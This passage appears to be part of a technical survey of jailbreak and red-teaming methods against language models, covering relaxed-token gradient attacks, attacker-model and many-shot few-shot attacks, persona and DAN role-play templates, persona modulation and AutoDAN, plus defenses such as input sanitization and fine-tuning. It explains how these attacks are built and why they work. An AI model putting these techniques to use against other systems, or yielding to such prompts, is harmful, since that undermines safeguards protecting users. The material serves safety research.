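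The winning team achieved a near-perfect score with GCG, but Maloyan and colleagues report that the public GCG code scored only 0.068 out of 1, barely more than PEZ and GBDA. ARCA's public code scored 0.358. Most of the winning team's lead therefore came from how it set up and ran GCG, not from the basic method. PEZ and GBDA might also have done much better with the same care.

One team in the competition found that starting from a known trigger for one string greatly sped up the search for a trigger for another, even when the two strings had nothing in common. An attacker on an ordinary chat model has no list of known triggers but can start from a suffix that worked on an earlier request.

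PEZ did much better in a comparison on image prompts. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) generated pictures from 100 prompts, then used several optimizers to find prompts that would reproduce the pictures. PEZ, GCG and a random-swap search each ran for 3,000 steps with CLIP similarity as the objective. Zico Kolter co-authored both this comparison and GCG.

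PEZ's prompts produced pictures closer to the originals than those from GCG or the random search, and PEZ took much less time. Its prompts were also closer in meaning to the original prompts. But GCG did slightly better on the CLIP objective, so PEZ's advantage came from something the objective didn't fully measure. Williams and colleagues observe that PEZ's prompts seemed to stay more on topic, and suggest that weight decay in its optimizer, which shrinks the stored vectors slightly, may make it less likely to rely on a few odd tokens.

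GCG and random search found prompts nearly as good as their best within about 25 steps, then improved very slowly. PEZ jumped between good and bad prompts and occasionally reached a new best one, so saving the best prompt found so far was very important.

Williams and colleagues don't explain why the ranking reverses on chat models, suggesting only that the models or the shape of the loss may be responsible. One possible reason is that an image prompt can improve one word at a time. If the picture shows a goblin in a forest, adding "tree" raises the similarity even if the rest of the prompt is nonsense. A chat model may keep refusing until several tokens work together, which would make PEZ's separate updates at each position less useful. PEZ's success on images was also limited, since captions from an ordinary captioning model did about as well or better on the comparisons with the original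 pictures and prompts.

Tuning GBDA looks less promising on a third task. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) attacked models that mark the part of an image a question refers to. The attack had to rephrase the question so that the model marked the wrong area. The team tried 36 combinations of learning rate, fluency weight and similarity weight for GBDA, which took about 31 hours on 24 A100 GPUs, or nearly 750 GPU-hours.

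GBDA remained the weakest of the four attacks on all six models and both datasets. For example, on the 7-billion-parameter version of LISA, its average success rate on the larger dataset was 3.2%, compared with 13.5% for asking a language model for one paraphrase and 26.6% for the new method, SPARTA.

This task was harder for GBDA than red-teaming in one respect. GBDA can't add or remove words, and Zinkovich and colleagues counted only grammatical paraphrases that kept the original meaning, whereas an adversarial suffix can be gibberish. Better settings may exist, because the best learning rate was the lowest one they tried and their grid didn't include the temperature. The result shows that tuning GBDA can take a lot of compute and still fail, but it doesn't show that GBDA would fail on a chat model.

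### Projected gradient descent on relaxed tokens

Geisler and colleagues' 2024 attack adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. Like GBDA, it feeds the model a blend of tokens at each position. But it stores the weights of the blend directly instead of computing them from scores, and it doesn't add random noise. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and move them against it.
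2. Project the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1 at each position.
3. If the weights at a position are spread over too many tokens, concentrate them.
4. Pick the token with the highest weight at each position, run the model on this real prompt, and save the prompt if it has the lowest loss so far.

In the earlier GBDA example, "tea", "ink" and "jam" had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose these are PGD's weights, and the gradients are 1, −0.5 and 0.5. A step of size 0.3 gives 0.37, 0.39 and −0.06, which add up to 0.70. The projection then adds 0.10 to each, which gives valid weights of 0.47, 0.49 and 0.04. If the gradients stay the same, the next step gives 0.26, 0.74 and exactly 0, because the projection sets weights that would be negative to zero and shifts the rest equally. After four steps, "ink" has all the weight.

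GBDA uses a softmax, which can't give a token a weight of exactly zero and shrinks the gradient for tokens with little weight. PGD's gradient isn't shrunk this way, so a token at zero can regain weight in a single step. This may explain part of PGD's advantage, although Adam partly compensates for GBDA's small gradients.

The third part addresses the discretization gap. Geisler and colleagues measure how spread out the weights are with the Gini index:

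S = 1 − Σⱼ qⱼ²

This measure is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even blend of two. For weights of 0.26 and 0.74, it is about 0.38. If the limit is 0.2, the method moves these weights away from an even blend, to about 0.11 and 0.89. It tightens the constraint gradually so the search can explore blends before it has to settle on tokens.

PGD also makes the suffix length adjustable. Each position has a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the model attends to it, and gradient descent can lower this number to 0, which removes the token. *Mask-GCG* later used adjustable masks to find and remove low-impact tokens from suffixes during a token-swap search.

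With a minute of processor time per request on Vicuna, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and the tuned GBDA on 40%. With 100 requests, PGD's four-point lead over GCG could easily be chance. Geisler and colleagues also tuned PGD and GBDA on Vicuna using 50 of the requests, which may have favored those two. However, they report that PGD matched GCG's attack results in as little as a tenth of the time. PGD's lead over GBDA is also too large to dismiss.

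Giving PGD and GCG the same time per request didn't give them quite the same amount of computation. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, so a minute per request meant 25 minutes for the whole batch. At the reported speeds, it made about 1,700 steps per request, while GCG made about 18. If a backward run takes twice as much computation as a forward run, and GCG's reported batch size of 256 is the number of swaps it tested per step, PGD used the equivalent of about 6,800 forward runs per request and GCG about 4,700. On this estimate, PGD's success rate at one minute shows that it can compete with GCG, but not that it succeeds more often with the same computation.

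Geisler and colleagues also tested PGD with parts removed. The average loss on Vicuna was 0.092 with only the new way of representing blends, 0.085 with adjustable length added, and 0.078 when the method also limited the spread of each blend. The standard errors were between 0.009 and 0.014, so the last two improvements could be noise. Geisler and colleagues conclude that the new representation accounts for most of the gain over GBDA. Limiting the spread, which was designed specifically to reduce the discretization gap, had no clear effect, although the projection already removes many tokens from the blends. In one attack on Falcon, the projection narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens per position to around ten.

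The gap between relaxed and real prompts remains. PGD sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better real prompt, and Geisler and colleagues note that real prompts seem much harder to find than relaxed ones. They tested Vicuna and two versions of Falcon but not Llama 2, the model on which PEZ and GBDA had failed most completely.

### Later relaxations

*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) updates relaxed tokens by multiplying each weight by exp(−γ × gradient), where γ is the learning rate, then dividing the results by their sum. The weights stay positive and add up to 1, so they don't need PGD's projection. In the example with "tea", "ink" and "jam", one step with γ = 0.3 raises the weight of "ink" from 0.24 to 0.33. Like softmax, this update never makes a weight exactly zero, so it doesn't by itself ensure that a blend becomes a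 single token. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to suffixes that work on several requests and models.

Other work changes the loss. The REINFORCE objective scores whole answers instead of a fixed target opening, and it works with both relaxed searches such as PGD and token-swap searches such as GCG. Geisler and colleagues report that it greatly improved both attacks with the other settings unchanged, though the gains they highlight are for GCG. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) also questions whether the opening of an answer determines the rest, and uses continuous optimization to reduce the compute GCG requires.

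*Claudini* provides the best evidence on equal compute. It tested 33 existing methods, including the relaxations GBDA, PGD and ADC. None of these relaxations beat I-GCG, the strongest existing method against OpenAI's safety classifier. These results don't contradict the time savings that Geisler and colleagues measured for PGD, because the tests fixed the suffix length, which may have removed one of PGD's advantages, and measured compute by counting operations, which doesn't capture the efficiency of running many requests in parallel.

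Relaxation itself doesn't explain why GBDA succeeded on only 4% of requests on Vicuna, since PGD also optimizes blends of tokens and did about as well as GCG on that model. PGD also shows that a search can do well while testing only one real prompt per step. Much of GBDA's weakness seems to come from its 2021 design and settings, although relaxed attacks haven't yet been shown to outperform the best token-swap methods at equal compute.

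PGD's success is weaker evidence about PEZ, because PEZ never feeds the model a blend of token embeddings. PEZ's results on image prompts suggest that its update can work when the loss rewards partial progress. It is still unknown whether better starting points, tuning or a different loss would make it work on a model like Llama 2.

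## Few-shot attacks, with examples shown to an attacker model or to the target

Researchers use "few-shot attack" for two quite different methods, both of which place worked examples ("shots") in a language model's prompt. In one, the red-teamer shows successful prompts to an attacker model, a second language model that then writes more prompts like them. In the other, the red-teamer shows the target model examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse, hoping that the target will continue the pattern. Both methods use readable text and need no gradients.

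### An attacker model that writes the prompts

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted test cases that ordinary users might type, which rules out gibberish like UAT's triggers. They attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and also used Gopher as the attacker model. The chatbot had a hand-written prompt to guide its behavior but, unlike Llama 2, had not been trained to refuse requests.

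"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" starts with zero-shot generation, which gives the attacker model an instruction but no examples. Gopher was given the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and continued it until there were 500,000 different questions. The chatbot answered each one, and a classifier estimated the probability that the answer was offensive. It flagged 18,444 answers, or 3.7%.

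The next stage, stochastic few-shot generation, uses this pool as a source of examples. For each new question, the method draws five old ones at random, puts them at the top of the list and has the attacker model write the next. The probability of drawing question x, which received answer y, is

P(x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)/T)

Here r is the classifier's probability that the answer is offensive, and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the draw favors successful questions. Suppose 40 of 1,000 questions succeed, each with r = 0.9, and the other 960 fail, each with r = 0.1. At T = 1, each successful question is 2.2 times as likely to be drawn as an unsuccessful one, so the first draw picks a successful question 8.5% of the time. At T = 0.1, the value Perez and colleagues used in their main experiment, each successful question is nearly 3,000 times as likely to be drawn, and the first draw picks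 one 99% of the time.

They also trained the attacker model, either by fine-tuning it on the successful questions or by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for eliciting offensive answers and penalized it for moving too far from its fine-tuned starting point. The table compares these methods with questions that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions' wording overlaps, so a higher value means less variety.

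| Source of the questions | Offensive answers (%) | Offensive questions (%) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 2.3 | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7 | 7.1 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.7 | 9.0 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9 | 13.5 | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3 | 18.9 | 84.4 |
| Human testers | 11.7 | 35.6 | 48.5 |

Showing the attacker model five examples doubled the success rate with little loss of variety. Reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty had a much higher success rate, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A developer learns little from so many similar questions, so comparing success rates alone would lead to the wrong choice of method if the aim is to find as many different weaknesses as possible.

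Lowering the temperature T had a different drawback: the attacker model's questions were themselves offensive more often. With a smaller attacker model of 7 billion parameters, lowering T from 1 to 0.001 raised the success rate from 5.4% to 13.4% and hardly changed Self-BLEU, but the share of offensive questions rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. Because the attacker model was increasingly provoking the chatbot with rude questions, the results are weaker evidence of how the chatbot treats polite users.

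These rates depend heavily on the classifier, which chose the examples and counted the successes. If it wrongly flagged the answer to a harmless question, the attacker model would write more questions like that one, and the classifier might well flag those answers too. The classifier labeled 84.5% of messages correctly in a test on hostile conversations, so some of the 18,444 flagged answers are probably false alarms. Perez and colleagues recommend that people or other classifiers check flagged answers when a classifier raises many false alarms.

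The method adapts easily to other problems, because the red-teamer only has to change the opening of the list and the test for success. Perez and colleagues generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the chatbot's answers contained one. Some were real numbers from the training data, including a hospital's, which the chatbot gave out as its own.

### HarmBench's version

Perez and colleagues looked for any offensive answer, whereas HarmBench tests whether an attack can produce one specified behavior. In its Zero-Shot method, an attacker model writes test cases for that behavior without feedback from the target model. Its Stochastic Few-Shot method starts with a pool of these test cases and improves it over several rounds. Mazeika and colleagues select examples from the pool by the target model's probability of producing the target string, rather than by a classifier's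 score for the answer. The target string is the compliant opening that GCG also optimizes for.

This change helps when the target refuses everything. A classifier would then score every test case near zero, so the method would have no basis for choosing examples. The target string's probability can still differ between test cases. If it is one in ten million for one test case and one in 100,000 for another, the method can choose the second, even though the target will almost certainly refuse both. As with GCG, though, making the target string more likely doesn't guarantee a harmful answer.

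The red-teamer also needs the target's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. This may be why HarmBench has no Stochastic Few-Shot results for the GPT and Claude models. Mazeika and colleagues left out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning methods because of the compute needed to train a separate attacker model for each behavior.

### How selection replaces the gradient

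In a few-shot search, the attacker model proposes whole prompts, and the target's scores determine which ones become examples for the next round. This requires no gradient, unlike GCG, which uses the gradient to propose token swaps and then tests some of them on the target.

Suppose an attacker model writes questions for the bakery's chatbot, and 10% of them ask about allergens. The allergen questions get the secret scone recipe 20% of the time and the others 2% of the time, so the overall success rate is 3.8%. Most of the best-scoring questions will be about allergens. If the attacker model is shown five of the best-scoring questions and then writes about allergens 60% of the time, the success rate rises to 12.8%. The attacker model can do this by imitating the examples, without being told why allergen questions work.

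This search can find only prompts that the attacker model is reasonably likely to write. It would practically never produce a GCG suffix, and it will miss a weakness if nothing in the pool comes close to it. But a filter that blocks gibberish won't stop its prompts. Selection helped much more on Vicuna 7B than on Llama 2. In HarmBench, the success rate on Vicuna 7B over all 400 text behaviors was 27.2% for Zero-Shot and 42.3% for Stochastic Few-Shot.

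### PAIR and TAP

Stochastic few-shot search reduces the target's answer to each test case to a score, which loses most of the information in the answer. PAIR and TAP, two attacks from 2023, let the attacker model read the target's answers. In PAIR, the attacker model writes a prompt, sees the answer and a score from a judge, and revises the prompt. TAP builds a tree by trying several revisions at each stage, and drops the least promising branches.

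If the bakery's chatbot refused to give recipes but offered to discuss ingredients, a score of zero would not record the offer. An attacker model that read the reply could ask about the ingredients next. Both methods can work with text answers alone, so they suit black-box attacks. Zheng, Pang and colleagues note in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* that attacks of this kind usually need only tens of queries, compared with the 256,000 candidate tests in a 500-step GCG run.

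The results depend on how well the attacker model performs. In *KDA*, Liang, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that PAIR and TAP rely on carefully written instructions to the attacker model. To avoid this, they fine-tuned Vicuna 13B on successful prompts from PAIR and two other attacks, along with some mixed prompts written by GPT-4o. Their attacker model succeeded on 88.5% of HarmBench's standard behaviors against Llama 2 7B Chat, while PAIR's score in HarmBench was 7.5%.

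That comparison is probably unfair to PAIR. Liang and colleagues allowed up to 120 attempts per behavior and stopped when HarmBench's own classifier counted a success, but they could not state how many attempts the HarmBench scores allowed. They also measured success at different query limits, which is better evidence, and report that their method was more efficient. They credit much of the improvement to the variety of the prompts.

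### Examples shown to the target

The other kind of few-shot attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists "tea: thé" and "ink: encre" and ends with "jam:", a capable model will probably continue with "confiture". It can do this without any change to its weights because it learned during training to continue all kinds of text, and continuing a list well requires working out what the entries have in common.

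An attacker can use the same ability against safety training by writing a fake conversation in which an assistant answers a series of forbidden questions, then adding a real request at the end. For the bakery's chatbot, the conversation might show an assistant giving away secret recipes for bread, jam and biscuits before a user asks for the scone recipe. This pattern makes the chatbot more likely to give the recipe despite its safety training, which makes a refusal likely, and adding more examples strengthens the pattern.

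Perez and colleagues saw something similar in longer conversations, where the attacker model and the chatbot took up to eight turns each. The longer the chatbot's unbroken run of offensive answers, the more likely its next answer was to be offensive. Its earlier answers may have served as examples, but a conversation with several offensive answers in a row is also likely to have an unusually provocative questioner, which could also explain the pattern.

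### Many-shot jailbreaking

Early versions of this attack used only a few examples, partly because models could not read long prompts. At the start of 2023, the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) was typically around 4,000 tokens. A year later, some models could take in a million or more. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack with hundreds of examples. They had a model without safety training write the answers, then shuffled the examples and placed them before the real request.

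The attack failed completely on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The requests covered violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and regulated goods such as drugs. The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

In a test with yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all adopt the bad behavior. The effect is therefore not specific to one developer's training. But getting a model to say "yes" to an unpleasant statement is much easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, so 128 examples may not be enough for other requests.

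Anil and colleagues also measured the average negative log-probability of a particular harmful answer. With n examples, it followed

loss = C · n^(−α) + K

This is a power law. C sets the general level of the loss, α how quickly it falls, and K the level it approaches as n grows. If K is zero, plotting the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of n gives a straight line with a slope of −α.

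Suppose C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The loss is 8 with one example, 2 with 16, 1 with 64 and 0.5 with 256. If every request behaved the same way, the answer's probability would be 0.03%, 14%, 37% and 61% respectively. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the loss. An attacker or developer can therefore test short prompts to estimate how many examples a successful attack will need.

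Safety training can change this curve by raising C or lowering α. If it doubles C to 16, reaching a loss of 1 takes 256 examples instead of 64, which is an obstacle only if they don't fit in the context window. If it instead lowers α to 0.25 and leaves C at 8, the attack needs 4,096 examples. Anil and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not make the loss fall more slowly as they added examples. Such training therefore increases the number of examples the attack needs but does not prevent it.

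In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as answering general-knowledge questions, also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. The evidence is only suggestive, because quite different processes can produce curves of the same shape. They also analyzed simplified models of induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it. They found two possible mechanisms that gave curves like the ones they had measured, but left it to later research to test whether real models work this way.

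Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer examples. The link to in-context learning would explain this, since larger models are often better at learning from a prompt. If the mechanism is the same, a defense might also damage a model's ability to follow harmless examples.

An attacker could use examples on familiar topics to get harmful answers about an unfamiliar one, if the examples are varied enough. Anil and colleagues tested this using requests about deception and leaving deception out of the examples. Examples drawn from all the other categories worked as well as ordinary ones, but examples about discrimination alone failed. Variety evidently helps the target generalize from the examples to questions on any topic.

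Adding a GCG suffix made harmful answers much more likely when the prompt contained no examples, but it had a far smaller effect in long prompts. Anil and colleagues suspect that a suffix works only near the position for which GCG optimized it. By contrast, an instruction to begin with a compliant phrase made the attack more effective at every prompt length they tried.

### Getting by with fewer examples

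Many open models of the time had context windows too short for hundreds of examples, and a few plain examples had no effect on Llama 2. Zheng and colleagues improved the attack by adapting the examples to the target's chat format and searching for the best combination of them. The search repeatedly replaces one example with a random one from a pool and keeps the change if it makes the desired first word of the answer more likely. It resembles a token-swap search without gradients, but it swaps whole examples, so the text stays readable.

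The table gives success rates in percent on 50 harmful requests, according to a classifier. Each attack had three random restarts.

| Target and number of examples | Plain examples | Search only | Adapted format only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5, 8 examples | 4 | 94 | 90 | 94 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, 8 examples | 0 | 0 | 38 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 32 examples | 8 | 18 | 10 | 88 |

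Either change alone was enough on OpenChat, but the attack needed both on the two Llama models, where testing each change separately would have made the attack look much weaker. The 8% success rate for plain examples on Llama 3 may consist of judging errors, because a search found a refusal phrase in every answer.

The 96% on Llama 2 is high for a model that PEZ and GBDA hardly ever broke, but the examples may sometimes have been very close to the request. Zheng and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates, and they list it as a source for the examples too. If the target repeats an answer from its prompt, the attacker learns nothing new. In an experiment on GPT-4, they removed examples that resembled the request, and the attack still reached 86% with only two examples, so copying is unlikely to explain most of its success.

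Llama 3.1 has a longer context window, which allows attacks with more examples. *PANDAS* (2025) changes both the content of the examples and how the attacker selects them. It reports success rates above 60% with 64 examples on the 8-billion-parameter version, on all three of its datasets. Unlike Anil and colleagues, it found no consistent gain from adding more examples. It suggests that models of this size make poor use of very long prompts, or that developers may have trained them against attacks with a particular number of examples.

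### Defenses against attacks with many examples

Shortening the context window would stop many-shot attacks, but users could no longer work with long documents. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Classifying and modifying the prompt before passing it to the model worked better, and in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic was still investigating how this affected the model's usefulness.

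Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, were more successful with fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by proper answers. They also tested input sanitization, in which the service removes the special markers for user and assistant turns from a user's message. The attacker then has to make up substitutes, which make the fake conversation look less like a real one.

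The table shows the percentage of inappropriate answers, averaged over two judges. The attacks used 48 examples, except on the third set of harmful requests, which used 28. In the last row, the questions were harmless and the examples showed an assistant insulting the user.

| Test set | Direct request, no defense | Attack, no defense | Attack, sanitization | Attack, fine-tuning | Attack, both defenses |
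|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 6.5 | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1.5 | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 2 | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Sanitization alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers but fewer than half of the insults. Fine-tuning worked on all four sets. It also slowed or stopped the fall in loss as the number of examples grew, which Anil and colleagues had not achieved. Ackerman and Panickssery think the difference comes from including conversations with made-up markers in the training data.

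Sanitization may work less well on larger models. When Anil and colleagues changed the markers on a Claude model, the attack became, if anything, slightly more effective, and the loss fell just as quickly with more examples. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect their small model had trouble recognizing text with made-up markers as a conversation.

The fine-tuning also may not hold up against longer prompts. On the first set of harmful requests, the loss still fell slowly as examples were added, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would begin to work at around 256 examples. They did not test this because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. Meta gives it as 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1, which should have left room for hundreds of examples.

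The fine-tuning had mild side effects. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and was just as good at learning a new task from examples, which suggests that a defense need not damage in-context learning. But in long, ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answers by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style and expect more varied training conversations to reduce it.

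Neither defense can protect a downloaded model from its own user, who can skip sanitizing the input and undo the fine-tuning with more fine-tuning. Both defenses are more useful to a company that keeps the model's weights private and controls its inputs.

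## Persona-based attacks and role-play templates

A persona attack asks the target model to answer as a character who would comply with the request. It describes the character and relies on the model to infer how they would answer, rather than giving examples of compliance as a few-shot attack does. For example, an attacker might ask a bakery's chatbot to play a retired baker who loves passing on family recipes, then ask for the scone recipe. Refusing would be out of character for the baker, which makes a refusal a less likely continuation of the text.

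### Hand-written templates

Users began writing persona-based attacks soon after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Many are templates, fixed texts to which a user can attach any request. The best known, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), tells ChatGPT to play a character that doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites over the course of a year. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. These averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. The researchers grouped them by wording into 131 families. Some add a second character who contradicts the first, or set the conversation in a fictional world, while others rely more on fake system settings than on a role.

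Shen and colleagues tested five templates from each of the 11 largest families on 390 questions about content that OpenAI's policy prohibits. They asked each question five times with each template. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target | Direct request | Average template | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 99.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 |
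| ChatGLM | 59.7 | 68.1 | 97.3 |
| Dolly | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.9 |
| Vicuna | 47.7 | 65.6 | 95.0 |

The direct requests succeeded so often because the prohibited content included political lobbying and financial advice, which most of the models usually provided when asked. On lobbying, the average template even lowered GPT-3.5's answer rate, from 96.7% to 89.6%. The questions about illegal activity are a better test of the templates. GPT-4 answered 1.3% of them when asked directly and 54.4% with the average template.

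### Why a role can weaken refusals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why jailbreaks work, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. DAN gives detailed instructions for playing a character and asks for answers that open with the character's name. The model follows these instructions because they look harmless, and a refusal is unlikely after such an opening. GCG relies on the same effect when it optimizes a suffix to make the model start with a compliant opening.

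Wei and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-4 using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' red-teaming. Asking for an enthusiastic opening worked on seven requests (22%), compared with two (6%) for a plain greeting. Forbidding common refusal phrases worked on eight (25%), while the reverse instructions worked on none. The first difference could be chance, but the second is less likely to be. Both experiments tested instructions that often accompany a role, so they don't show how much the role itself contributes.

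The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Safety training uses far less varied text than the first round of training, so a model may have learned to write in a villain's voice without learning to refuse in one. The clearest evidence comes not from personas but from Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of them, compared with only 3% in plain English. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read Base64 but not to reliably refuse requests written in it. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand the code.

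The best evidence on persona attacks comes from Claude v1.3, which Wei and colleagues believe Anthropic had trained to refuse harmful role play. The most effective public template in their test worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude. On another 317 requests, it worked on 86% with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, although their results list a 9% success rate for one template.

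Safety training can therefore block the templates it covers, as mismatched generalization predicts. But Claude also refused a harmless question inside these templates, which suggests that it had learned to recognize the templates more than the harm. It remained vulnerable to other attacks. One of them, which combined Base64 with instructions about the answer's opening and style, worked on 84% of the requests.

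Wei and colleagues could study these commercial models only from the outside, and they call their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two explanations as a hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends mismatched generalization to combined attacks. It proposes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination is less similar to what the model saw in safety training.

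### Persona modulation

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, automated the writing of personas. Their attack has four stages:

1. Choose a category of harm, such as promoting disinformation.
2. Write a question meant to bring out that harm.
3. Choose a persona likely to answer the question harmfully, such as a propagandist.
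4. Write a prompt that gets the target to adopt the persona.

The fourth stage takes the most manual work, because models often decline to adopt such personas. Shah and colleagues used GPT-4 as the attacker model for the last three stages. The human attacker writes one prompt that makes GPT-4 act as a research assistant, then reuses it for every category. GPT-3.5 generally failed as the attacker model.

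Shah and colleagues listed 43 categories of harm that providers prohibit. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one question, five personas and three prompts per persona, and each target answered every prompt three times. This produced 45 answers per category and 1,935 per target. Each category required less than $3 and ten minutes. For comparison, each target also answered every question 20 times with no persona. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge based on GPT-4 labeled as harmful.

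| Target | No persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 42.48 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 61.03 |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.23 | 35.92 |

These rates count every answer, so they aren't inflated by picking the best of many attempts. Shah and colleagues describe the result on GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase, but the baseline of 0.23% is only two of 860 answers. Two more harmful answers in the baseline would have cut the increase to 92-fold. The rise of 42 percentage points is a more stable measure.

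Shah and colleagues labeled 300 answers themselves. The judge missed about 41 of the 120 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 8 of the 180 harmless ones. If its error rates were the same on GPT-4's answers to the persona prompts, about 62% of those answers would be harmful.

A more serious problem is that many of the questions were mild. The disinformation question asked how someone might spread their perspective widely, and the genocide question asked about population control. GPT-4 had no reason to refuse these, so the low rates without a persona mostly reflect how mild the questions were. With a persona, the same questions often produced bigoted or extreme opinions. That is a failure, but a different one from getting a model to give dangerous information it would otherwise refuse to provide.

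The results by category partly fit this reading. The average rate across the three targets was 96% for xenophobia and 81% for sexism, but 10% for malware and 3% for theft. There are exceptions, such as insider trading at 71%.

Claude 2 was the most vulnerable target, even though Claude v1.3 had resisted nearly all the public role-play templates. Training against familiar personas may not have protected against newly written ones, or the mild questions may have given Claude 2 less reason to refuse. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

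A person can improve the attack by correcting unsuitable personas and continuing the conversation after the first answer. Shah and colleagues report that this produced harmful answers to almost all the questions, including detailed instructions for making drugs and laundering money. They estimate that it takes 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for a successful attack written entirely by hand. Their examples of the improvement are selected, so they show that such answers are possible but not how often they occur.

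### AutoDAN evolves a template

Unlike PAIR, persona modulation never checks its prompts against the target while writing them. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) checks its prompts using a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly selects, recombines and alters the best ones. A language model creates the first population by rewriting a hand-written DAN template in many ways.

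AutoDAN scores each template J by how likely it makes the target string:

S(J) = log p(target string | J + request)

This is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so a higher score is better. The search works on whole templates and on individual words:

- **Selection.** The best few templates pass to the next round unchanged. AutoDAN draws parents for the remaining places with probabilities proportional to exp(S). If three templates have scores of −1, −2 and −3, it picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.
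- **Crossover.** Two parents exchange sentences at several points. One template for the bakery might describe the retired baker well while another has a better opening, and a crossover can combine the two.
- **Mutation.** A language model rewrites some of the resulting templates, changing the wording while keeping the meaning.
- **Word choice.** Each word gets the average score of the templates that contain it, which AutoDAN then averages with the word's score from the previous round. High-scoring words replace near-synonyms in other templates.

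AutoDAN's search stops when the target's answer contains no common refusal phrase or after a set number of rounds. Like GCG, AutoDAN is a search-based attack, since feedback from the target determines which candidates it keeps. It needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on the 520 requests in AdvBench. The table gives success rates in percent, as judged by a language model. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to another language model, here GPT-2, so gibberish scores high.

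| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Perplexity of the Llama 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN | 34 | 3 | 23 |
| GCG | 88 | 43 | 1,028 |
| AutoDAN | 92 | 66 | 54 |

AutoDAN took about 12 minutes per request on an A100, and GCG took about 15. The starting template strongly affected the success rate. On Llama 2, a simpler version of the search succeeded on 28% of requests when it started from a generic instruction to answer everything and on 42% when it started from DAN. Adding rewriting by a language model and the search over words raised the 42% to 66%. These tests left out Llama 2's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN did poorly against Llama 2 with a strong system prompt.

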